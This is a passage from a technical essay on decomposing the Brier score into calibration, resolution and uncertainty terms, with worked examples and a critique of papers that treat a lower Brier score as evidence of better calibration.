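Substituting this into the refinement gives the three-term formula:

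$$\mathrm{BS} = \overline{|p - c|^2} - \overline{|c - b|^2} + \left(1 - |b|^2\right)$$

The calibration term ranges from 0 to 2, and it reaches 2 only if the forecaster is always certain and always wrong. The resolution is the average of |c − b|², which is zero if the class frequencies are the same whatever the forecast. The uncertainty is 1 − |b|², the score from always forecasting the base rates. Refinement can't be negative, so resolution can't exceed uncertainty. The two are equal when the forecast determines which class occurs.

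### A worked example

Suppose a classifier predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for half the cases, and the classes in that half occur with frequencies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For the other half it predicts (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which exactly matches the class frequencies in that half. The base rates are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

In the first half, |p − c|² is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. In the second half it is zero, so the calibration term is the average of the two, 0.03. In each half, the squared distance between the frequencies and the base rates is 0.06, so the resolution is 0.06. The uncertainty is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.66.

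| Term | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.03 | reliability, miscalibration, calibration loss |
| Resolution | 0.06 | discrimination |
| Uncertainty | 0.66 | entropy of the base rates |
| Refinement (uncertainty minus resolution) | 0.60 | refinement loss, sharpness |

The Brier score is 0.03 − 0.06 + 0.66 = 0.63. Scoring the cases directly gives mean scores of 0.62 and 0.64 for the two halves, which also average 0.63. Recalibration would replace the forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which removes the calibration term and lowers the score to 0.60.

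Part of the calibration term comes from forecasting the wrong overall class frequencies. The classifier's average forecast is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), while the base rates are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, prove that adding the base rates minus the average forecast to every forecast lowers the Brier score, unless the two already agree. Here the score falls by the squared distance between them, 0.015, which is half the calibration term. The correction requires the base rates but no labels for individual cases. It makes some forecasts worse, since it moves the second half's forecast from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which was exactly right, to (0.1, 0.45, 0.45).

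Resolution does not depend on the numbers a forecaster attaches to the groups. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two market analysts who always give either a 20% or a 70% chance that prices will rise. Prices rise 20% of the time when Analyst A says 20%, and 70% of the time when A says 70%. They always rise when Analyst B says 20%, and never rise when B says 70%. If both analysts use the two forecasts equally often, A has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement of 0.37, while B has a calibration term of 1.13 and a refinement of 0. B's score is about three times as bad, but an investor who noticed the pattern could turn B's forecasts into perfect ones. Yates thinks a smart investor should prefer B.

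### Sanders, Murphy and Siegert

Yates traces the two-term form to a 1963 paper by Sanders on weather forecasting. Sanders called the calibration term "reliability" and the refinement "resolution", for which smaller values are better. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the refinement into uncertainty and a new measure of resolution, for which larger values are better. Writers still use the names inconsistently. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, calls Sanders's resolution "sharpness" and uses "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts.

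After years of research on weather forecasts, Sanders reported in 1973 that the calibration term was usually much smaller than the refinement term. Forecasts four days ahead scored worse than forecasts one day ahead mainly because their refinement was worse. Sanders concluded that removing all miscalibration would not improve forecasting skill significantly.

The formula became easier to understand after Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that each term is a Brier score or a difference between two Brier scores. Someone only needs to score three sets of forecasts on the same cases:

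- the forecasts as issued, which score 0.63 in the worked example
- the recalibrated forecasts, which state c in each group and score 0.60
- the base-rate forecast, which scores 0.66

The calibration term is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, 0.63 − 0.60 = 0.03. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. Uncertainty is the base-rate score, 0.66.

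Written this way, the split works for any score and any choice of reference forecast. Siegert considers the base rates a poor reference when the outcomes have a trend or a seasonal pattern that anyone could use. He illustrates this with forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, scored in degrees with the continuous version of the ranked probability score. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to a forecast that used only the overall record, and 0.043 degrees relative to one based on the previous summer's temperature. The calibration term was 0.002 degrees in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the reference.

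The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the cases in a group received identical forecasts. If researchers bin similar forecasts, the terms add up to the score of the bin's average forecast instead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on a day that stays dry and an 80% chance on a day when it rains. The average score of these forecasts is 0.40. If both are in one bin, the formula treats them as two forecasts of 70%, which have an average score of 0.58. Siegert includes the difference in the calibration term, but other meteorologists have included it in the resolution.

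### Every proper score splits the same way

The derivation used squared distances, but a similar split holds for any strictly proper score. The expected score S(p; c) of reporting p when the true frequencies are c is d(p, c) + e(c), where d(p, c) is the penalty for misreporting and e(c) is the expected score of an honest report. The average score is therefore the average of d(p, c), which is the calibration term, plus the average of e(c), which is the refinement term.

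To obtain the other two terms, consider someone who always reports the base rates. In a group with frequencies c, this person's average score is d(b, c) + e(c). It is also a weighted sum of the scores for each class, with the entries of c as the weights, so averaging over the groups replaces c with b and gives e(b). The average of e(c) is therefore e(b) minus the average of d(b, c), and

$$\overline{S} = \overline{d(p, c)} - \overline{d(b, c)} + e(b)$$

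Bröcker proved this for any finite number of classes in 2008, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with the result for yes-or-no events.

For log loss, d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and e is the Shannon entropy. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* presents this version for forecasts over several classes. The worked example gives:

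| Score | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Log loss | 0.052 | 0.086 | 1.089 | 1.055 |

The calibration term is half the resolution under the Brier score and about 61% of it under log loss. Under either score, the calibration term is zero only if the forecasts are fully calibrated, but the two scores weight the same errors differently.

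Bröcker also shows when one forecaster must have at least as much resolution as another. Suppose a rule, possibly random, that uses only forecaster A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical relationship to the outcomes as forecaster B's. Then A's resolution is at least as high as B's under every strictly proper score. For example, rounding can't raise resolution, because anyone who has the exact forecasts can produce the rounded ones. Recalibration can't raise it either, because the new forecast is a function of the old one. Recalibration leaves resolution unchanged if different forecasts stay different, and can lower it if some of them become the same.

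*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends the split to other kinds of forecasts, such as a single number for next quarter's inflation. Pohle applies it to average forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. He finds no sign of miscalibration at any horizon he reports, but the forecasts for the next quarter are much worse than those for the current one. The difference comes from lower resolution, as it did in Sanders's weather forecasts.

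The score can also be split without grouping the forecasts. Yates writes it as the uncertainty, plus the variance of the forecasts, plus the squared distance between the average forecast and the base rates, minus twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes. In the worked example, this gives 0.66 + 0.135 + 0.015 − 0.18 = 0.63. For yes-or-no events, Hebling Vieira rearranges this into three terms that are never negative. They measure the difference in spread between forecasts and outcomes, how far their correlation falls below 1, and the difference between their averages.

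### Whole vectors or one class at a time

The Brier score is a sum over classes, so researchers can also split each class's part and add the results. For class k, they group cases by the probability p_k, ignoring the rest of the vector. This measures departures from class-wise calibration, whereas grouping by the whole vector measures departures from full calibration.

The forecaster who issues the six orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has class-wise but not full calibration. After the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the classes occur with frequencies (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). The squared distance between these two vectors is 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.015, and it is the same for the other five forecasts.

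| Grouping | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By whole vector | 0.015 | 0.142 | 0.667 | 0.54 |
| Class by class | 0 | 0.127 | 0.667 | 0.54 |

The score and the uncertainty are the same under both methods. Grouping by whole vector gives a larger calibration term and a larger resolution, because it detects differences that cancel out within a single class. Recalibrating whole vectors could lower this forecaster's score to 0.525, while recalibrating each class separately would change nothing. The class-by-class calibration term is never larger than the whole-vector one.

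*Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) defines class-wise calibration error as this sum over classes and notes that every proper score has a similar class-by-class split. Log loss is harder to split by class than the Brier score because it depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred, but Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux prove in *Beyond calibration* (2022) that it has a class-wise split too.

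Different methods can lead to different explanations for a bad score. Resin's reexamination of histogram binning on CIFAR-100 also covers a version that rescales the new probabilities to sum to 1.

| Version | Brier score | Class-wise calibration term | Class-wise resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| Rescaled | 0.532 | 0.036 | 0.494 |

When each class is assessed separately, the version without rescaling is nearly calibrated but has lost most of its resolution. Resin also estimates the terms in a way that targets full calibration, by rescaling the recalibrated probabilities. With these estimates, most of the difference between the two versions is in the calibration term. The results differ because we need the whole vector, not just one class's probability, to see how far the sum is from 1 and correct it by dividing by the sum.

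*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* suggests using class-wise calibration when the probabilities don't add up to 1. Resin doubts that such probabilities can be interpreted or used for decisions. I think the whole-vector split is right in principle for a forecast over mutually exclusive classes, because its calibration term includes every error that recalibration could remove. The class-wise split is mainly useful because it needs far less data.

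Both methods assume that class 1 means the same thing in every case, which is true of image labels but not of forecasting tournaments. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and it does, and a 30% chance that a minister will stay in office, and the minister does. The average Brier score is 0.58. "Yes" occurred both times, so the uncertainty and resolution are zero and the calibration term is 0.58. If the organisers had instead asked whether the minister would leave, the forecaster would have said 70% both times, and "yes" would have occurred once. The score would still be 0.58, but the uncertainty would be 0.5 and the calibration term 0.08.

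*Weighted Brier Score Decompositions for Topically Heterogenous Forecasting Tournaments* deals with this by averaging the terms over the possible ways of matching up the answers to different questions. Its data come from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, in which questions had between two and five answers. The paper gives every question the same number of answers by adding ones that never occur and always have a forecast of zero, which doesn't affect anyone's Brier score.

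### Grouping loss

Cases with the same forecast can have very different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients. Half of them could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to a subgroup in which only 20% do. Then 60% of the patients have cancer, as forecast, but the forecast is off by 40 percentage points for every patient.

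Kull and Flach call this part of the score the grouping loss. It is the average of |c − η(x)|², the squared distance between the class frequencies c in a group and the true class probabilities η(x) of its members. For the cancer patients it is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

The refinement is the grouping loss plus the average of 1 − |η(x)|², which Kull and Flach call the irreducible loss because no classifier with the same inputs can avoid it. The whole score is therefore

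$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{BS}] = \mathbb{E}\,|p - c|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,|c - \eta(X)|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[\,1 - |\eta(X)|^2\,]$$

The calibration term and the grouping loss add up to the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. This distance is the penalty in the proof that the Brier score is proper for classifiers.

Kull and Flach illustrate the split with eight cases and two classes. Their classifier ignores one of the two inputs, and that input determines the true probabilities.

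| Cases | Forecast for class 1 | True probability of class 1 | Times class 1 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |

Class 1 occurs in three of the four cases with a forecast of 0.9 and in two of the four with a forecast of 0.3. The calibration term is 0.0625. The grouping loss is also 0.0625, and all of it comes from the first four cases, where the classifier gives the same forecast to cases that are certain to be class 1 and cases that have an even chance. The irreducible loss is 0.375, so the total score is 0.5. A second classifier that forecasts 0.4 instead of 0.3 has a better score, 0.47, because its calibration term is smaller. Its grouping loss is the same because it groups the cases the same way.

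Grouping loss is also the resolution that a classifier fails to get from its inputs. In the earlier weather example, the classifier that ignores air pressure and always forecasts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is fully calibrated, with a resolution of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.14. The classifier that uses pressure correctly has a resolution of 0.14 and no grouping loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) relates zero grouping loss to statistical sufficiency, which here means that the forecast keeps everything in the inputs that helps predict the class.

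Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) explain in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that the three parts of the score need different remedies. Recalibration can remove only the calibration term. Reducing the grouping loss requires a classifier that retains more of the information in its inputs, and reducing the irreducible loss requires better inputs.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes η(x). Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They take cases with similar forecasts, divide them into regions by their inputs, and compare how often the event occurs in each region. If a classifier forecasts a 70% chance of the event for a set of cases, and the event occurs 60% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, the grouping loss for that set is at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. Differences within each half could make it larger.

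Perez-Lebel and his co-authors correct their estimate for two sources of error. First, frequencies in small regions differ by chance even if the true probabilities are the same, so an uncorrected estimate would be too high. Second, putting different forecasts in the same bin hides distinctions that the classifier made. If forecasts from 50% to 100% share a bin, the classifier appears to ignore the difference between a case it rated 55% and one it rated 95%. The method subtracts an estimate of this effect.

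They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language classifiers, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same estimator to language models' confidence in their own answers, by checking whether the error rate differs between subgroups of answers with the same confidence.

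## Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better calibrated forecasts, though a common explanation draws that conclusion from the definition. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, seven of which are rainy, is perfectly calibrated. Yet each forecast misses its outcome by 0.3 or 0.7, so the average one-column Brier score is 0.21.

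### How recent papers describe the score

Many lists of calibration metrics include the Brier score. Lane (2025) catalogues 82 metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* and counts the Brier score among the best known. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) describe a one-column Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration and a score of 1 as complete miscalibration.

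Sumler and colleagues are right about the two ends of the scale. A score of 0 requires forecasts that are certain and correct, and a score of 1 requires forecasts that are certain and wrong. Their description fails between the ends, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster of yes-or-no events can have any score from 0 to 0.25. In their own example, a model always gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and they argue that it deserves a poor calibration score because its confidence is so far below its accuracy. But its one-column Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who correctly gives every flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. They do acknowledge that the score combines accuracy with calibration and can favour confident models over well-calibrated ones.

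*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, asks multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. The model picks an answer and reports the probability that it is correct, and the benchmark computes the one-column Brier score of that probability. The paper says that "lower values indicate better calibration", but two perfectly calibrated models can get different scores. A model that guesses at random and reports 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that can always rule out two wrong answers, guesses between the other two and reports 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is worse even though this model is right twice as often.

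The comparison goes wrong partly because the benchmark scores only the chosen answer. A model could pick a wrong answer, report 0% confidence in it, and get a perfect score. The full Brier score over all four answers would be 0.75 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) warns against scoring only the top class for this reason, and proves that a classifier that is always wrong can have a top-class error close to zero when there are many classes. With 100 classes, a classifier that gives 2% to a wrong class and spreads the rest evenly has a top-class squared error of 0.0004, but its full Brier score is about 0.99.

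According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), ECE and the Brier score both test whether confidence matches accuracy, while a third measure, AUROC, tests whether confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. But the Brier score also depends on this separation. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time:

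| Model | ECE | AUROC | One-column Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% confident | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% confident on half the questions and right on 90% of them, 50% confident on the rest and right on 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Confidence matches accuracy in both models, so the whole difference in Brier score comes from separation.

Medical researchers have made a similar mistake with scores for separate classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict clinical conditions and reports their Brier scores under the heading "Brier Calibration Loss". The scores were much worse for patients who had a condition than for those without it, and the paper interprets this gap as miscalibration. But a perfectly calibrated model can have an even larger gap. If 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, its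 one-column score is 0.81 for the patients who have it and 0.01 for the others.

The paper also reports that giving more weight to positive cases in training improved the score for patients with the condition but worsened it for the others and overall. Doubling every forecast in the example to 20% would have the same effect, changing the two scores to 0.64 and 0.04 and raising the overall score from 0.09 to 0.10. The paper's ECE measurements showed the same trend, so its conclusion about miscalibration may be correct, but the gap between the classes' Brier scores is not further evidence for it.

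Other recent papers describe the score more carefully. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), on combining forecasts from several language models, measures accuracy with the Brier score and calibration with ECE, and notes that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score. The abstract of *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* lists the Brier score as a calibration measure, but the introduction explains that proper scores assess overall quality, including resolution as well as calibration.

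### Five forecasters

The Brier score fails two requirements for a measure of calibration. Equally well calibrated forecasters should get equal scores, and better calibrated forecasters should get better scores.

Suppose two kinds of day are equally common. The true probabilities of dry, rainy and snowy weather are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on the first kind and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) on the second. The table gives five forecasters' predictions for the first kind of day. The first four swap their first two probabilities on the second kind, while the base-rate forecaster gives the same forecast every day. The confidence gap is the difference between a forecaster's confidence and how often the favoured class occurs.

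| Forecaster | Forecast | Confidence gap | Calibration term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Slightly overconfident | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.355 |
| Certain | (1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Less informed | (0.754, 0.146, 0.100) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Base-rate | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0 | 0 | 0.585 |

The truthful forecaster scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. The overconfident and certain forecasters distinguish the two kinds of day equally well, but their probabilities are too extreme, so each scores 0.34 plus the squared distance between their forecast and the true probabilities.

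The less informed forecaster mistakes one kind of day for the other about 6.6% of the time. Days the forecaster identifies as the first kind are dry 0.934 × 0.8 + 0.066 × 0.1 = 75.4% of the time. The forecaster knows this and forecasts a 75.4% chance of dry weather on those days. The other two probabilities are calculated the same way, so the forecasts are fully calibrated.

The truthful, less informed and base-rate forecasters are all fully calibrated, so under the first requirement they should get the same score, but their scores are 0.34, 0.40 and 0.585. The Brier score also fails the second requirement, because the overconfident forecaster has a better score than two of the calibrated ones. The certain forecaster has the same score as the less informed forecaster to two decimal places, even though the certain forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

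These results hold for full, class-wise and confidence calibration. A fully calibrated forecaster also meets the other two definitions, and the overconfident forecaster fails all three.

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet every forecaster with positive skill has a lower Brier score. If a lower score meant better calibration, those forecasters would have to be better than perfectly calibrated.

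The lower Brier score correctly reflects overall quality, because the overconfident forecaster's probabilities are closer to the true ones than the less informed forecaster's are. But someone who chooses a model by its Brier score may get a badly calibrated one. *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026), citing a 2017 paper by Assel and co-authors, notes that the Brier score can favor a clinical model that is miscalibrated but separates patients well over a better calibrated one that separates them only moderately well. The paper therefore recommends assessing calibration and discrimination separately.

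### Simulated patients

*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as one of five common misconceptions. To test this belief, Hoessly simulated 1,000 patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scored three sets of forecasts on the one-column scale. The table gives the medians over 5,000 runs.

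| Forecast | Average forecast minus event rate | One-column Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0 | 0.166 |
| True risk plus 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.176 |
| True risk plus or minus 0.1, at random | 0 | 0.176 |

Hoessly replaced forecasts below 0 with 0 and forecasts above 1 with 1, so the average bias in the second row is slightly less than 0.1. The second model overstates nearly every patient's risk, while the third overstates and understates risks equally often. They have the same score because the expected penalty for each error is its square, whether the forecast is too high or too low.

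The two models differ in calibration. In the third model, a forecast of 60% is equally likely to come from a true risk of 50% or 70%, so the event happens in 60% of those cases, as forecast. This fails only near the ends of the scale, where, for example, a forecast of 5% can only come from a true risk of 15%. Under the one-column score, the calibration term is about 0.009 for the second model, which has a constant bias, and 0.001 for the third, which has random errors. The second model's errors are mostly miscalibration, which recalibration could remove. Recalibration would barely help the third model, whose errors mostly reduce resolution by mixing patients with different risks.

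Comparing scores between different groups of patients is even less reliable. Hoessly also took true risks from statistical models of osteoporosis and smoking, fitted to an American health survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. A model that added 10 percentage points to every true osteoporosis risk had a median score of 0.064. A model that predicted every true smoking risk exactly scored 0.168. The osteoporosis model predicted an average risk of about 17% for a condition that 7% of people had, but its score was much lower because osteoporosis is rarer than smoking.

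A skill score puts these two models in the right order. The base-rate forecast scores 0.065 for osteoporosis and 0.194 for smoking, so the biased osteoporosis model has a skill of about 2% and the perfect smoking model about 13%. But even after allowing for the base rate, a skill score can still favour the worse-calibrated model. In two other simulations, half of the patients had the event on average. When true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, forecasts with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179. When more of the true risks were near 50%, perfect forecasts scored 0.200. The imperfect forecasts had the better Brier and skill scores because true risks varied more among their patients.

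The journal version, Hoessly (2026), *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, adds an example in which a model predicts 44.5% and 100% for two patients whose true risks are 20% and 80%. Hoessly gives the model's expected score as 0.20, lower than the 0.21 for perfect forecasts of two patients with risks of 30% and 70%. The 0.20 is a small arithmetic error. The patients' own uncertainty contributes 0.16 and the model's errors contribute 0.05, so the biased model also scores 0.21. Forecasts of 40% and 100%, which overstate each patient's risk by 20 percentage points, would score 0.20 and show that a biased model can score lower than perfect forecasts for different patients.

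### The best score and the scores above it

People who use the Brier score as a calibration metric often point out that it is proper. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, lists it among the standard calibration metrics and describes it as "minimized only when the predicted probabilities match the true empirical frequencies".

A forecaster with the best possible expected score must be calibrated, because only the true probabilities achieve that score. But as Chidambaram and Ge point out, having the best score is a stronger condition than being calibrated. Many calibrated forecasters don't have it, including the less informed forecaster and the base-rate forecaster. The argument also doesn't apply to two forecasters who both fall short of the best score, which is the usual situation in practice.

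A forecaster can become less calibrated while approaching the best score. Suppose the base-rate forecaster from the weather example gradually learns to tell the two kinds of day apart, and its forecasts move in a straight line from the base rates to the true probabilities.

| Forecast on the first kind of day | Brier score | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.585 | 0 |
| (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) | 0.571 | 0.34 |
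| (0.625, 0.275, 0.10) | 0.401 | 0.175 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.340 | 0 |

The score improves at every step. But the forecaster goes from perfectly calibrated to badly underconfident as soon as it makes different forecasts for the two kinds of day. The favoured class then occurs 80% of the time, while the stated confidence is only 46%. Only the last step restores perfect calibration.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also contrasts the Brier score with ECE, which a model can push towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. This is a good reason to report a Brier score, but not to call it a calibration metric. Such a model is confidence-calibrated, so its ECE should be close to zero. The Brier score penalises the model for failing to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which is a lack of resolution.

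### One term out of three

Another defence is that the Brier score contains calibration. It does, since the score equals the calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty, but this only helps if the other two terms are known. When two forecasters predict the same cases, the uncertainty is the same for both, so

$$\mathrm{BS}_A - \mathrm{BS}_B = (\text{calibration}_A - \text{calibration}_B) - (\text{resolution}_A - \text{resolution}_B)$$

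In the weather example, let A be the slightly overconfident forecaster and B the less informed one. A's calibration term is larger by 0.015, but A's resolution is also larger, by 0.245 − 0.185 = 0.06, so A's score is lower by 0.06 − 0.015 = 0.045. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell that A is worse calibrated.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) describes the Brier score as a measure of overall performance that captures both model fit and calibration. In Sanders's weather forecasts, the calibration term was usually much smaller than the refinement term. When this happens, most of the difference between two scores comes from something other than calibration.

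### A low score as a guarantee

A very low Brier score does guarantee that miscalibration is small in absolute terms, because refinement can't be negative and so the calibration term can't exceed the score. Gruber and Buettner prove this bound and use the square root of the Brier score as an upper limit on calibration error. They also show that class-wise error, top-class error and ECE never exceed full calibration error when measured on a comparable scale, so the same limit applies to them.

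The limit is usually too high to be useful. The truthful forecaster in the weather example scores 0.34, which guarantees only that the confidence gap is at most √0.34 ≈ 0.58, although the actual gap is zero. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points, the score would have to be 0.0025 or lower, which is possible only if the outcomes are almost perfectly predictable.

Gruber and Buettner prove that the limit and the calibration error converge as a classifier's accuracy approaches 100%. But high accuracy can also come from a rare event, and then a small absolute error can be a huge relative one. Suppose 0.1% of card payments are fraudulent and a model gives every payment a 5% chance of fraud. Its expected Brier score is

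$$2 \times (0.049^2 + 0.001 \times 0.999) = 0.0068$$

The model's probability of fraud is fifty times too high, even though its Brier score looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 2 and the bound holds, since the calibration term is 0.0048. In a million payments, the model predicts 50,000 frauds, but there are about 1,000. A bank that staffed its fraud team according to these forecasts would hire far too many people.

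Always forecasting the base rate of 0.1% would score 0.0020, so the model's skill score is about −2.4. A fully calibrated forecaster can't do worse than the base rates in the long run. A small sample can produce a negative skill score by chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation with a million payments, so the score indicates miscalibration.

### When a change in the score does measure calibration

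A lower Brier score does mean better calibration in one common situation. Gruber and Buettner prove that when a researcher passes one model's forecasts through a one-to-one function, which keeps different forecasts different, the change in the expected Brier score equals the change in the calibration term.

Applying a one-to-one function to a forecast keeps the same cases grouped together, so the refinement stays the same and any change in the score must come from the calibration term. The unchanged refinement also follows from Chidambaram and Ge's more general rule that a function of a forecast can't have better refinement than the forecast itself.

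In the weather example, a one-to-one function that changes two probability vectors turns the truthful forecasts into the overconfident ones, and another turns them into the certain ones. All three forecasters have a refinement of 0.34, so their scores differ only in the calibration term. No function turns the truthful forecasts into the less informed ones, because the less informed forecaster sometimes makes different forecasts on days when the truthful forecaster makes the same one.

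Temperature scaling is one-to-one. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, and anyone who knows T can reverse this. In the overconfident forecast (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the largest probability is 18 times each of the others, but it should be 8 times. A temperature of about 1.39 corrects this, because 18 to the power 1/1.39 is about 8. The forecast becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the score falls from 0.355 to 0.34, which removes the whole calibration term of 0.015.

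Temperature scaling doesn't change the certain forecaster's predictions, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. A different one-to-one function that replaces (1, 0, 0) with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would remove all of that forecaster's miscalibration.

Chidambaram and Ge tested several recalibration methods on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to fit each method, and 40,000 others to test it. Three of the methods were:

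- Temperature scaling, which is one-to-one.
- Isotonic regression, which replaces probabilities with a step function of themselves that never decreases. It can give the same value to different probabilities.
- Mean replacement, which gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy on the 10,000 images, and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other 999 classes. Chidambaram and Ge designed it to show how easily a trivial method can reduce ECE.

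| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.2195 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.0453 | 0.2413 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 0.2751 |

Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0078. Because temperature scaling is one-to-one, it can't change the refinement term, so 0.0078 is also an estimate of how much the calibration term fell. The Brier score fell by only 3%, while ECE fell by almost three quarters. One reason for the difference is that the Brier score squares the errors, so a confidence gap of 0.094 contributes only about 0.009. The other is that most of the Brier score is refinement.

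The other two methods, mean replacement and histogram binning, reduced ECE but made the Brier score worse. Both merge different forecasts. Mean replacement had by far the lowest ECE, but it also had the highest Brier score because it removed all the information in the model's confidence about which predictions were more likely to be right. Anyone who read the Brier score as a calibration measure would conclude that these methods had made calibration worse, although the confidence gaps had shrunk.

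Mean replacement leaves the top class unchanged, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem with it. Gruber and Buettner argue that recalibration methods should be one-to-one, not just preserve accuracy. They point out that a method can be calibrated and preserve accuracy while giving only two forecasts for yes-or-no events, such as one number in place of every forecast above 50% and another in place of every forecast below 50%.

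Applying a one-to-one function to forecasts can also change their accuracy. Yates's Analyst B always favored the wrong outcome, so replacing 20% with 100% and 70% with 0% is one-to-one and makes every forecast correct. The whole fall in the Brier score, from 1.13 to 0, counts as an improvement in calibration.

Of two one-to-one recalibration functions applied to the same model, the one that gives the lower expected Brier score also gives the lower calibration term. A researcher can therefore choose a temperature by minimising the Brier score on held-out data, without estimating calibration error directly.

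The difference between two separately trained models' Brier scores usually isn't the difference between their calibration terms, because their refinements usually differ too. But a researcher can recalibrate each model with its own one-to-one function and see how much its score falls. Temperature scaling usually removes only part of the miscalibration, so the fall is a lower bound on the original calibration term, apart from sampling error. For the vision transformer, that bound is about 0.0078. From its score of 0.2273 alone, we would know only that the term was at most 0.2273.

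## Estimating the score and the calibration error from test data

The vision transformer's Brier score and ECE came from the same 40,000 test images, but the ECE is a less trustworthy estimate. Unlike the Brier score, which is simple to estimate, calibration error is hard to estimate, and the result depends partly on the researcher's choices.

### The score is a plain average

The mean of the test cases' individual Brier scores estimates the expected score. If the cases are independent draws from the population of interest, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible test sets equals the expected score. The researcher has no settings to choose. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of cases.

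The truthful forecaster in the weather example scores 0.06 on 80% of days and 1.46 on the other 20%. The mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the standard error of the mean over 1,000 days is 0.018.

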